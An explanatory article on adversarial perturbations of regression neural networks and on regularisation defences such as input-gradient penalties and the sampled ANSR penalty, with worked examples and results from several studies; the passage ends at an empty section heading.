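# Regularisation defences that make regression neural networks stable against adversarial inputs

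## What is an adversarial input to a regression network?

A regression network is a neural network that outputs a real number or a vector of real numbers, whereas a classification network outputs a label such as "cat" or "spam". People use regression networks to estimate house prices, steering angles and the remaining life of engines. An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the network's prediction by a large amount. Most research on adversarial inputs has been about classification. In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) studied regression and proposed a defence by regularisation, which means adding a term to the training loss to discourage the network from learning unwanted kinds of function. Their term grows when the prediction changes too much between neighbouring inputs.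 Any added term that grows with the output's sensitivity to input changes is a stability penalty.

An attack that shifts a regression network's prediction can do real harm. In *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), an imperceptible change to a camera image moved a driving network's steering prediction from 0.1 to 21 degrees. Whether the car then swerves depends on the rest of the system. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found in a simulator that some driving systems had controllers or GPS-based rules that overrode the network's wrong prediction. Image-quality networks predict the score a human viewer would give a picture, and *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points to online advertising, where an attack could win a high score for a poor image.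 In maintenance, *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) showed that altering NASA turbofan sensor data badly distorted networks' estimates of an engine's remaining life.

### Squared error and the input gradient

Here x is an input with D features, y is its true value and f(x) is the network's prediction. The residual is f(x) − y. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss over many examples, and the usual loss for regression is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Its average over a data set is the mean squared error. The square root of that average is the root mean squared error, which has the same units as y.

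Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and differentiates with respect to the input. The output gradient ∇f(x) lists, feature by feature, how fast the prediction changes as that feature changes. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss:

∇(f(x) − y)² = 2(f(x) − y) ∇f(x)

For squared error, the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by twice the residual. Backpropagation, which already supplies the gradients for training, finds both with little computation.

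A linear function with three features is small enough to attack by hand:

f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃

Its output gradient is (3, −2, 1) at every input. Take the input (1, 1, 1), where the prediction is 2, and let the true value be 1.5. The residual is 0.5 and the squared error 0.25. (The loss gradient happens to be (3, −2, 1) as well, but only because twice 0.5 is 1.)

### How large is a small change?

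Three norms are commonly used to measure Δ, the change to the input. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of Δ, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature. The attack radius ε is the largest size of Δ the attacker may use, so it must be stated together with the norm. For example, a radius of 0.1 under the L-infinity norm lets the attacker change every feature by up to 0.1, whereas under the L1 norm the absolute changes to all the features can add up to at most 0.1.

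The units used to measure a perturbation also matter. Nguyen and Raff normalised each feature using training-set statistics, then allowed an L-infinity radius of 0.1. For 8-bit images, a natural unit is 1/255, the gap between neighbouring levels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a model should not react to changes smaller than the precision of its input.

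How much damage can a change of a given size do? For small Δ the prediction moves by roughly ∇f(x)·Δ, the sum over features of gradient times change. The largest value this sum can take when Δ has size at most 1 is the dual norm of the gradient. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use this definition and note the pairs that matter: L1 is dual to L-infinity, and L2 is dual to itself. The L-infinity case is easy to check. Each feature can contribute at most ε times the absolute value of its gradient entry, and it does so when it moves by the full ε in the direction of that entry's sign. Adding up the contributions gives ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derive the best change for the other norms in the same way. For the three-feature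 example with a radius of 0.1 the results are:

| Norm that limits the change | Dual norm of the gradient | Most damaging change | Shift in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1: 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 |
| L2 | L2: √14 ≈ 3.74 | (0.080, −0.053, 0.027) | 0.374 |
| L1 | L-infinity: 3 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.3 |

The gap between the rows is modest with three features but large with hundreds, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained why adversarial inputs exist. If the gradient entries have average size m, an L-infinity attack of radius ε on n features shifts a linear output by εmn, which grows with n even though no single feature moves by more than ε. Nguyen and Raff's data sets include Boston Housing, which has 13 features, and CT Slices, a set of measurements from medical scans, which has 384. If the average size of the gradient entries were 0.05 in both, an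 attack of radius 0.1 would shift the first prediction by 0.065 and the second by 1.92.

A network with several outputs has a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, instead of a single gradient, which makes the most damaging change to the input harder to find. Balda and colleagues show that under an L2 radius this change points along the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the Jacobian. Under an L-infinity radius the problem is NP-hard, so attackers use approximations. On several tabular data sets, some of them industrial, the Jacobian-based attack in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* did more damage than random changes.

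### Two things to maximise

An attacker can try to make the prediction wrong by maximising its error against the true value, (f(x + Δ) − y)², as Nguyen and Raff's attacker does. The attackers of Liu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues instead try to move the prediction, whatever the true value, by maximising the output deviation, |f(x + Δ) − f(x)|.

In the running example, moving the input from (1, 1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9, 1.1) raises the prediction from 2 to 2.6. The output deviation is 0.6, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.21. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the worst squared error for a linear model is the square of the sum of two terms, the absolute residual and the radius times the dual norm of the weights. Here that is (0.5 + 0.6)² = 1.21. Moving the input the opposite way, to (0.9, 1.1, 0.9), lowers the prediction to 1.4. This also produces the largest possible output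 deviation, 0.6, but it makes the prediction more accurate, reducing the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01.

Output deviation has the practical advantage that an attacker does not need to know the true value. The attacker can assume that the network is roughly correct and try to move its output as far as possible. Balda and colleagues give the example of a network that adds colour to grey photographs, where the right colours are generally unknown.

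The two measures are also closer than the example suggests, because the absolute attacked residual is at most the absolute clean residual plus the absolute output deviation. In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang (2025) prove a version for averages that gives both upper and lower bounds. They show that the expected worst squared error against the true regression function (the mean of y at the original x) lies between one fifth of a total and twice that total. The total is the expected clean squared error plus the expected worst squared deviation, minus the noise in y that no function of x could predict. A stability penalty therefore makes sense as a defence against either attacker, since it keeps the deviation down while the ordinary loss keeps the clean error down, and together they limit the attacked error.

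### No boundary to cross

A classifier assigns a label to each region of its input space, and an attack succeeds when it pushes an input across a boundary. Regression has "no natural margin", as Balda and colleagues put it, so every shift in the output counts, and larger shifts count more. The error also has no upper limit, whereas a classifier can do no worse than get every answer wrong. The attacks in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) raised an undefended network's root mean squared error on a wine data set from 0.75 to over 15.

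Researchers who want a success rate therefore have to choose a threshold. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), an attack succeeds if it changes the output by at least a fixed amount. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) studies networks that read brain signals. Its attack looks for the smallest input change that pushes the prediction past the true value by a set amount in a chosen direction. Zhang and colleagues report that a single change, applied to every frame of a driving video, shifted steering by more than 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images. The same attack could not have had a higher success rate with a threshold of 10 degrees. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and an average error or deviation at a stated radius is more informative. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (Yu, Yu and colleagues,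 2024) remarks that the field has no formal definition of a regression attack. The paper itself describes stability in terms of output deviation, but its attacks target the error.

A second complication is that the output sometimes should change. In classification, it is reasonable to assume that a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, but a house with slightly more floor space is worth slightly more, so a regression network should raise its estimate. Suppose the true value in the running example is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5. At the attacked input, the true value is then 2.1 and the prediction is 2.6, so the squared error is still 0.25. The figure of 1.21 assumes that the true value stays at 1.5.

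Whether the true value should be treated as fixed when the input changes depends on what the attacker does. In the property example of *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025), a seller gives false information to get a higher valuation, but the house's real worth stays the same because the house has not changed. If the seller had built an extension, the same altered record would be honest and the higher estimate correct. Liu and colleagues assume that viewers would give the same score to any image within the radius, which is plausible when they cannot see the difference. Nguyen and Raff make the same assumption for tables of house and crime data, but admit in a footnote that it is not strictly true. They also conclude that a defence for regression should allow some output change, since a network that ignores small input changes will be wrong wherever those changes alter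 the true value.

### FGSM and PGD

The standard attacks assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the network and its weights and can compute gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. For squared error the attacker computes the residual and the output gradient, multiplies them to get the direction of the loss gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by the full radius in that direction:

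x̃ = x + ε · sign(2(f(x) − y) ∇f(x))

FGSM pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error. For a linear function, its single step is exactly the worst change within a given L-infinity radius. In the running example, that step gives (1.1, 0.9, 1.1).

Neural networks are not linear, and the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to the function a little further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual benchmark. For an L-infinity radius it works as follows:

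1. Start at x, or at a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point and move every feature by a small step in the direction of its sign.
3. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Nguyen and Raff used ten steps of 0.025 with a radius of 0.1. In the running example, each step raises the prediction by 0.15, so it rises from 2.00 to 2.60 after four steps. The other six steps have no effect because the projection undoes them. On a curved function, those later steps let the attack change direction along the edge of the allowed region.

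Balda and colleagues point out that FGSM fails with squared error when the prediction is exactly right. The residual is then zero, so the loss gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Had the true value in the example been 2, FGSM would have found no increase in error, although both (1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.1, 0.9) give a squared error of 0.36. An attacker who maximises the squared output deviation always meets this problem at the start, because the deviation of an unaltered input is zero. Starting from a random point solves the problem, as does following the sign of the output gradient, which does not involve the residual.

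To test how close PGD comes to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. This evidence comes from classifiers on two image data sets and may not carry over to regression. PGD also shows only that a certain amount of damage is possible, so a weak result may mean that the network is stable or that the attack failed. The attack can fail because of gradient masking, when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although harmful inputs still exist.

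### Lipschitz constants and numerical stability

Nguyen and Raff's hypothesis is that adversarial inputs are a symptom of numerical instability in the function the network has learned. A learned function is numerically stable, in their sense, if |f(x) − f(x + Δ)| stays below some small threshold whenever Δ is small. (Numerical analysts would more often call this good conditioning, and keep the word stability for the algorithm that evaluates a function.)

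The absolute condition number measures the network's sensitivity at a single point x. It is the dual norm of the output gradient at x, which is the rate at which the prediction moves under the worst infinitesimal change to the input. The global Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so an attack of radius ε can move the output by at most Kε. The local Lipschitz constant at x is the largest such ratio between x and nearby points.

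For the linear example, with changes measured in the L-infinity norm, all of these equal 6, and 6 × 0.1 gives back the deviation of 0.6. They differ when the function is curved. Take f(x) = x² for inputs between −10 and 10, and attack the input 0 with a radius of 0.1. The global constant is 20, the steepness of the curve at its ends, so the global bound allows a deviation of 2. The true worst deviation is 0.01, which the local constant of 0.1 gives exactly. Nguyen and Raff prefer the local version because a global limit protects the steepest part of a function but gives little information about the flatter parts. The condition number underestimates the deviation here, because the gradient at 0 is zero, which suggests that no small change could move the output.

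## How does penalising the input gradient limit the damage?

A small change Δ to the input x moves the prediction by roughly ∇f(x)·Δ, so a network with small gradients should be hard to attack. A gradient penalty adds the size of the gradient at each training point to the training loss. The protection this gives depends largely on how accurate the linear approximation ∇f(x)·Δ is.

For a linear function the relation is exact. For a curved one, a Taylor expansion leaves a remainder:

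f(x + Δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·Δ + remainder

Leave the remainder aside for the moment. The worst output deviation within a radius ε is then the same as for a linear function with the same gradient: ε times the gradient's dual norm. For an L-infinity radius this gives

max |f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≈ ε ‖∇f(x)‖₁

Liu and colleagues state this as a theorem for image-quality networks and build their defence on it. A defender who expects L-infinity attacks should therefore penalise the L1 norm of the gradient, and one who expects L2 attacks should penalise the L2 norm.

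The remainder is where the trouble lies. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, bound it by a quantity ω(ε), the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere for changes up to size ε. They work with a classifier's loss, but the same step gives a bound for a prediction, if ω measures errors in both directions:

|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ ε × dual norm of ∇f(x) + ω(ε)

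For f(x) = x² the error is ε² at every input. With a radius of 0.1, the first-order estimate at x = 3 is 0.6 and the true worst deviation is 0.61, which is close enough. At x = 0, where the gradient vanishes, the estimate misses the deviation entirely. A gradient penalty acts directly on the first term of the bound only. (Finlay and Oberman do report that ω stayed small in their image classifiers when they trained with a finite-difference form of the penalty.)

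The same reasoning works for a network with several outputs, where the largest singular value of the Jacobian replaces the gradient's L2 norm. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) uses this value to estimate how far an image can move before a network's internal features move by a set amount, dividing that amount by the singular value. The method gives no estimate when the singular value is below 0.001, because a near-zero derivative measured at a single point would produce an enormous "safe" radius.

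### Penalise the output gradient or the loss gradient?

With an output-gradient penalty, the training loss for one example is

(f(x) − y)² + λ ‖∇f(x)‖₁²

where the weight λ sets how much accuracy the network may give up for stability. In the running example the gradient is (3, −2, 1), its L1 norm is 6, and the penalty is 36λ.

The worst deviation is proportional to the gradient norm, but the penalty uses the norm squared. Finlay and Oberman derive the square from an attacker who has no fixed radius but whose gain is reduced by a term that grows with the size of the change. Write g for the dual norm of the gradient. A change of size t gains the attacker about tg, minus t²/(2δ), where a larger δ reduces the amount subtracted. The net gain is largest at t = δg, where it equals δg²/2, which is proportional to the squared norm. Squaring also makes the penalty act more strongly at steep points.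 Cutting the norm from 6 to 5 lowers the penalty by 11λ, while cutting it from 2 to 1 lowers it by 3λ.

Finlay and Oberman trace gradient penalties to Drucker and LeCun, who penalised the input gradient of the loss in 1991, before adversarial inputs were studied, so that networks would do better on new data. Lyu and colleagues proposed gradient penalties as a defence against attacks in 2015. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) penalised large Jacobians to shrink the network's Lipschitz constant, and Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) penalised the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient. Results were mixed, and according to Finlay and Oberman, none of these penalties had matched multi-step adversarial training before their own. Almost all of this work was on classifiers, whose outputs can move freely as long as the top label stays the same, so it provides little evidence of how well the penalties protect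 a regression network.

One choice that classification research passed down matters a great deal for regression. Many of these penalties, including Finlay and Oberman's, act on the gradient of the loss and not on the gradient of the prediction. Nguyen and Raff used a loss-gradient penalty too, as a baseline for their own defence. For squared error the loss gradient is 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), so the squared L1 penalty becomes

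4(f(x) − y)² ‖∇f(x)‖₁²

The residual now multiplies the whole penalty, so the penalty is zero at any training point the network fits perfectly, however steep the network is there. The table gives both penalties for the running example, without λ, and the squared error after the worst L-infinity attack of radius 0.1. In the last row the function is ten times steeper, with gradient (30, −20, 10).

| Case | Output-gradient penalty | Loss-gradient penalty | Attacked squared error |
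|---|---|---|---|
| Residual 0.5 | 36 | 36 | 1.21 |
| Residual 0 | 36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Residual 0, ten times steeper | 3,600 | 0 | 36 |

The problem is easy to see in the complete training loss. Adding the loss-gradient penalty to the squared error gives

(f(x) − y)² × (1 + 4λ ‖∇f(x)‖₁²)

A network large enough to fit every training point exactly reduces this penalty to zero without becoming any flatter. The penalty still has some effect earlier in training, while the residuals are large, and on noisy data it continues to affect a network that stops short of a perfect fit. Even then, it is strongest at the points the network predicts worst, which aren't necessarily the points where the network is steepest.

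Penalising the loss gradient can be justified because an attacker who maximises squared error follows that gradient. For a small enough radius and a non-zero residual, it gives the rate at which the error grows. In the first row of the table, this first-order term contributes 0.60 of the rise from 0.25 to 1.21, and the squared output deviation contributes the other 0.36. The squared deviation remains when the residual is zero, and only the output-gradient penalty acts on it.

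### Training with a derivative in the loss

Ordinary training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. Once the loss itself contains a derivative with respect to the input, training has to differentiate twice. Double backpropagation, the method of Drucker and LeCun, does this as follows:

1. Run the network forwards to get f(x).
2. Run backpropagation to the input to get ∇f(x), and keep a record of every operation used.
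3. Compute the penalty from ∇f(x) and add it to the squared error.
4. Run backpropagation again, through the operations of both earlier steps, to get the derivative of the total with respect to the weights.

The last step is the most computationally demanding, because the computer has to store and differentiate a calculation that already includes a full backward pass. Finlay and Oberman judged in 2019 that the method did not scale to large networks, and Liu and colleagues repeated that judgement in 2024. Both papers replace the exact derivative with a finite difference, which estimates the slope from how much the function changes over a short step.

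For the L1 norm, the step goes along the sign of the gradient. Let d = sign(∇f(x)) and let h be a small step size. Then

‖∇f(x)‖₁ ≈ |f(x + hd) − f(x)| / h

In the running example, d is (1, −1, 1). With h = 0.01, the input moves to (1.01, 0.99, 1.01) and the prediction rises from 2 to 2.06. Dividing this increase of 0.06 by h gives 6, the correct norm. Training computes the direction with one ordinary backward pass, holds it fixed, and evaluates the network once more at the shifted input. The penalty then contains only two predictions and no derivatives, so computing its gradient takes a single backpropagation. For an L2 penalty, Finlay and Oberman use the gradient scaled to length 1 as the direction.

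The substitute saved considerable computing time. Finlay and Oberman used it to train defended classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, which was about 50% longer than undefended training. The extra evaluation still uses memory, and Liu and colleagues had to adjust their batch sizes to fit it on an 11-gigabyte card.

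A one-step attacker of radius h would also choose the shifted input x + hd to push the prediction upwards. The finite-difference penalty is therefore λ/h² times the squared change in output under a tiny attack. With λ = 0.0005 and h = 0.01, the multiplier is 5. So the method is closely related to adversarial training, except that it never uses the true value y.

Penalising the input gradient also takes more computation when a network has many outputs, because each output has its own gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. A network that adds two colour channels to a grey photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 131,072 outputs. Random projection avoids this by combining the outputs into a single number, whose gradient takes one backward pass. At each training step, it multiplies each output by a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds up the results. On average over the random signs, the squared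 L2 norm of the gradient of this sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the Jacobian, because the cross terms between different outputs cancel.

Suppose a second output with gradient (1, 0, 2) joins the running example. When the two signs agree, the combined gradient is (4, −2, 3) or its negative, with squared length 29. When they differ, it is (2, −2, −1) or its negative, with squared length 9. The average is 19, the sum of 14 from the first output and 5 from the second. Its square root, about 4.36, is an upper limit on the largest singular value, here about 4.03, so reducing the average also pushes down the worst L2 deviation. Any single draw of signs is noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of training steps.

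### The image-quality study

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of an output-gradient penalty on regression networks. They used four networks that score image quality without a reference image: HyperIQA, DBCNN and LinearityIQA, which are convolutional, and MANIQA, a vision transformer. They trained the networks on 80% of LIVEC, a collection of photographs that people had rated online, and tested them on the other 20%. Scores run from 0 to 100. The step size h was 0.01 throughout, and λ was 0.001 for HyperIQA, 0.0005 for DBCNN and LinearityIQA, and 0.003 for MANIQA.

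Two of the four attacks were white-box. FGSM used a radius of 0.005, presumably on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, where it is slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps. The Perceptual Attack searches for an image that changes the score, using a similarity measure to keep the image looking like the original. The other two attacks were black-box, so the attacker had no access to the network's gradients. One added a single pattern, computed on a different quality network, to every image. The other computed changes on a substitute network and transferred them.

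The table gives root-mean-square values in points on the 100-point scale, first without the penalty and then with it. The clean error is measured against human ratings, and the other columns show the output deviation.

| Network | Clean error | FGSM | Perceptual | Universal | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 9.9 → 12.6 | 19.2 → 7.9 | 6.4 → 0.1 | 10.6 → 8.1 | 13.7 → 10.1 |
| DBCNN | 10.9 → 13.1 | 32.8 → 19.1 | 64.0 → 14.5 | 14.8 → 10.9 | 6.5 → 5.3 |
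| LinearityIQA | 12.7 → 13.2 | 48.1 → 37.0 | 115.7 → 80.9 | 20.8 → 19.4 | 14.8 → 12.4 |
| MANIQA | 26.1 → 23.8 | 15.5 → 6.6 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 5.8 → 5.6 | 7.8 → 6.7 |

The output deviation fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the exception, MANIQA under the Perceptual Attack, is negligible. The penalty also reduced the gradients on the test images, as the theory requires.

The penalty cut HyperIQA's deviation under FGSM by more than half, but raised its clean error by about a quarter. Its error against human ratings under FGSM fell from 25.7 to 16.8. Whether the loss of clean accuracy is marginal, as Liu and colleagues call it, depends on how often attacks happen. Measured by mean squared error, the penalty improves HyperIQA's overall accuracy only if more than about 14% of the images have been attacked with FGSM. For LinearityIQA the threshold is about 1%, because the penalty reduced its clean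 accuracy very little.

LinearityIQA remained highly vulnerable even with the penalty. A change of about one brightness step per pixel still moved its score by 37 points. Under FGSM, the penalty only raised the rank correlation between its scores and the human ratings (1 for identical order, −1 for reversed order) from −0.38 to −0.35, so poor pictures still tended to outscore good ones. HyperIQA's rank correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.81. Part of the difference may come from the penalty weight λ, which was twice as large for HyperIQA. When Liu and colleagues raised λ towards 0.003, the deviation under FGSM kept falling in all four networks, but rank correlation on clean images generally fell too.

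MANIQA's results need careful interpretation. Without a defence, it had an error of 26.1 on clean pictures but a rank correlation of 0.88, so it put the pictures in roughly the right order but scored them at the wrong level. FGSM reduced the undefended network's error slightly, to 24.9, much like the attack in the running example that pushed the prediction towards the true value.

FGSM is also the attack that suits this defence best. Squared deviation has a zero gradient at an unaltered image, so Liu and colleagues had their attacker push the score directly, up if it was 50 or below and down if it was above. On the undefended DBCNN this produced a deviation of 32.8, against 14.6 when the attacker used a squared-error objective. This is the right way to attack, but it means every FGSM step follows the sign of the output gradient, forwards or backwards, and the penalty had trained the network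 to be flat along that line. The gains against the two black-box attacks, which move the image in other directions, were much smaller. Liu and colleagues attribute this to black-box attacks being weaker to begin with, leaving less to improve. That fits DBCNN but does not explain LinearityIQA, where the universal pattern caused a deviation of 20.8 and the penalty removed only 1.4.

On the defended HyperIQA, both black-box attacks did more damage than either white-box attack. This is a common sign of gradient masking, but the comparison is unfair because the universal pattern had a scale of 0.04 and FGSM a radius of only 0.005. Liu and colleagues also tried an iterated FGSM of varying strength, and the defended HyperIQA had a smaller average deviation than the undefended model at every strength. The scores of individual images could still change greatly. At the strongest setting, ten steps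 with a radius of 0.01, the score of one high-quality image moved by 23.3 points with the penalty and 53.3 without it, and that of one low-quality image moved by 49.8 points with the penalty and 55.4 without it.

### How long should the finite-difference step be?

In theory a shorter step gives a better estimate of the gradient. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, where the slope is 6, a step of 0.01 gives 6.01 and a step of 1 gives 7. Liu and colleagues trained DBCNN with four step sizes, keeping λ at 0.0005, and attacked each version with FGSM:

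| Step size h | Clean error | Output deviation | Rank correlation of scores before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 14.1 | 19.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 12.4 | 28.8 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 18.8 | −0.44 |

The shortest step gave by far the most stable network but also the least accurate. Liu and colleagues chose 0.01 as a compromise. They write that robustness was worse at 0.1 and 1. The rank correlation was worse at both, but the deviation at h = 1 was marginally smaller than at 0.01. A network can have a small deviation just because its scores all lie close together, which may have happened here. For DBCNN at the same setting, the clean error is 13.1 in the paper's main results and 14.1 in this comparison, so differences of about a point mean little.

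The gap between the first two rows is far larger than that, which suggests that DBCNN's function bends noticeably within 0.01 of an image. If it were nearly linear over that distance, steps of 0.001 and 0.01 would give almost the same slope, and the two networks would have had similar results. The attack radius was 0.005, and at that distance the remainder in the Taylor expansion is probably not negligible for this network, so a small gradient at the image itself only partly guarantees stability.

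### Later tests of the defence

The larger comparisons of defences for image-quality networks have mostly left out the gradient penalty. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) benchmarked 25 defences, all of which clean up the input, train on attacked images or average predictions over random noise. The version published the next year (Gushchin, 2025) extends the list to 30. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026), which studies networks that judge a picture against a pristine reference, cites the gradient penalty but compares its own method with other forms of adversarial training and with defences that clean up the input. It also points out that training on attacked images requires a target score for each one, and the human rating of the original may no longer be quite right. A penalty on the output gradient avoids this difficulty because it needs no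 target, although it does assume that the score should hardly change.

*Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty directly on three networks trained on KonIQ-10k, a set of about 10,000 rated photographs. The networks were Linearity (the LinearityIQA of the earlier study), KonCept, and TReS, which adds a transformer to a convolutional network. The attack used PGD to raise the predicted score, with L-infinity radii from 2/255 to 10/255 and steps of 1/255. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings on clean images, then the score increase under eight-step PGD. The increase is an area under a curve across the radii, so only the ratios between increases are meaningful.

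| Network | No defence | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 0.926; 1.82 | 0.904; 1.48 | 0.855; 1.37 |
| KonCept | 0.915; 1.19 | 0.794; 0.25 | 0.815; 0.08 |
| TReS | 0.918; 1.09 | 0.887; 0.75 | 0.886; 1.09 |

The penalty reduced the score increase by 19% on Linearity, 79% on KonCept and 31% on TReS. Liu and colleagues had also found Linearity hard to protect. On KonCept, the penalty greatly reduced accuracy, and adversarial training gave more protection with a smaller loss of accuracy. On TReS, adversarial training gave no protection against this attack, so the penalty was clearly the better choice. The penalty protected all three networks better than adversarial training did against a universal pattern.

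Meleshin and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, a layer designed not to amplify changes, so they had no reason to overstate the penalty's benefits. Under eight-step PGD, their own method tied with the penalty on Linearity and did worse on the other two, but kept more clean accuracy on all three. Their one-step results are weaker evidence, because a single step of 1/255 from the original image falls short of even the smallest radius, and the paper gives two different figures, 0.265 and 0.305, for the penalty's one-step result on Linearity. Training with the penalty was also slower than adversarial training, despite the penalty's reputation as a faster substitute. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took 2.3 times as long as in undefended training with the penalty, and 1.8 times as long with adversarial training.

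## How does ANSR decide which output changes to penalise?

During training, Nguyen and Raff's defence, Adversarial Numerical Stability Regularization (ANSR), randomly alters copies of each input, runs the network on them and measures how far the prediction moves. It penalises only movements that look too large given the training data. ANSR does not use the input gradient.

### The plain sampled penalty

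Nguyen and Raff start from a simpler loss. For one training example and squared error it is

(f(x) − y)² + λ E[(f(x) − f(x + Δ))²]

where E is the average over changes Δ drawn uniformly from a norm ball, the set of all changes smaller than a radius ε. For the L-infinity norm this means drawing each feature's change independently between −ε and ε. A constant network would pay no penalty and nobody could attack it, but it would also be useless. The squared error pulls the network back towards the data, and λ again sets the balance.

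For a linear function, this is equivalent to a gradient penalty. Each feature's change has a mean square of ε²/3 and the cross terms average to zero, so the penalty is ε²/3 times the squared L2 norm of the gradient. In the running example, with gradient (3, −2, 1) and radius 0.1, the penalty is 0.047. The worst change in the same ball has a squared deviation of 0.36, and Nguyen and Raff concede that an average over the ball may not adequately cover the region where adversarial inputs lie. However, the penalty uses only predictions, so it needs no double backpropagation. It also captures some curvature. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, a gradient penalty is zero, but the sampled penalty is tiny and positive.

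Stability training, an earlier method for image networks, has the same structure. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, penalised the distance between a network's outputs for an image and for a copy with Gaussian noise. They kept the noisy copies out of the task loss because including them had cut an image-ranking score from 7,312 to 5,065 at the strongest noise. With stability training, the score was 7,368. They were targeting everyday distortion rather than attacks, and accuracy on heavily compressed ImageNet photographs rose from 61.1% to 67.9%. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, name the L2 distance as the straightforward choice for regression, although their experiments are on classifiers.

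### Leaving room for reasonable changes

Nguyen and Raff identify a flaw in the plain penalty they start from. For any λ above zero, it penalises every change in the output, including changes that the true function also makes. Gradient penalties have the same flaw. If the network is already flatter than the true function, either kind of penalty makes it underfit.

A one-feature example shows how much this matters. Suppose the true function is a straight line with slope w, and the feature has a mean square of 1. The slope that minimises the average loss is then

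w / (1 + λε²/3)

With λ = 1, the penalty flattens the line by 0.3% at a radius of 0.1 and by 25% at a radius of 1. The objection is therefore serious only for large radii.

Ideally, the penalty would be zero whenever the network's output changes no more than the true function's. Nobody knows the true function, so Nguyen and Raff estimate its change from the training data. For each training input x, they find the nearest other training input, x′, and use the difference between their targets, |y − y′|, as a threshold. ANSR penalises only output changes larger than this threshold.

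A threshold taken from a neighbour only makes sense at about the neighbour's distance, so they also give each training point its own sampling radius, β times the distance from x to x′. The full loss is

(f(x) − y)² + λ E[(f(x) − f(x + Δ))² · 1{|f(x) − f(x + Δ)| > |y − y′|}]

where Δ now comes from the ball of radius β‖x − x′‖. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Nguyen and Raff chose the two settings by random search, with λ between 0.1 and 10 and β between 0.5 and 8, and estimated the average from 100 samples:

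```
once, before training, for each training point i:
    j         = index of the nearest other training input
    radius    = beta * distance(x[i], x[j])
    threshold = |y[i] - y[j]|

at each training step, for each point i in the batch:
    p     = f(x[i])
    total = 0
    repeat 100 times:
        delta = uniform random change smaller than radius
        move  = p - f(x[i] + delta)
        if |move| > threshold:
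            total = total + move^2
    loss = (p - y[i])^2 + lambda * total / 100
```

Each training point therefore needs 101 predictions per step, compared with one in ordinary training. This is practical for the networks in the paper, which have a single hidden layer as wide as the input. Zheng and colleagues used one noisy copy per image for a much larger image network, and added the penalty only in a final stage of training.

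Suppose two neighbouring districts have median house values of 20 and 22, in thousands of dollars, and their inputs are 0.5 apart. The threshold is 2, and with β = 2 the sampling radius is 1. Suppose also that four sampled input changes move the prediction by 1.5, −0.8, 2.5 and 3.0. Only the last two exceed the threshold, so the penalty is (6.25 + 9) / 4 = 3.81. Without the threshold, all four would count and the penalty would be 4.54. If the prediction for the first district is 21, its squared error is 1, and the total loss ranges from 1.38 at λ = 0.1 to 39.1 at λ = 10.

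### The link to local Lipschitz continuity

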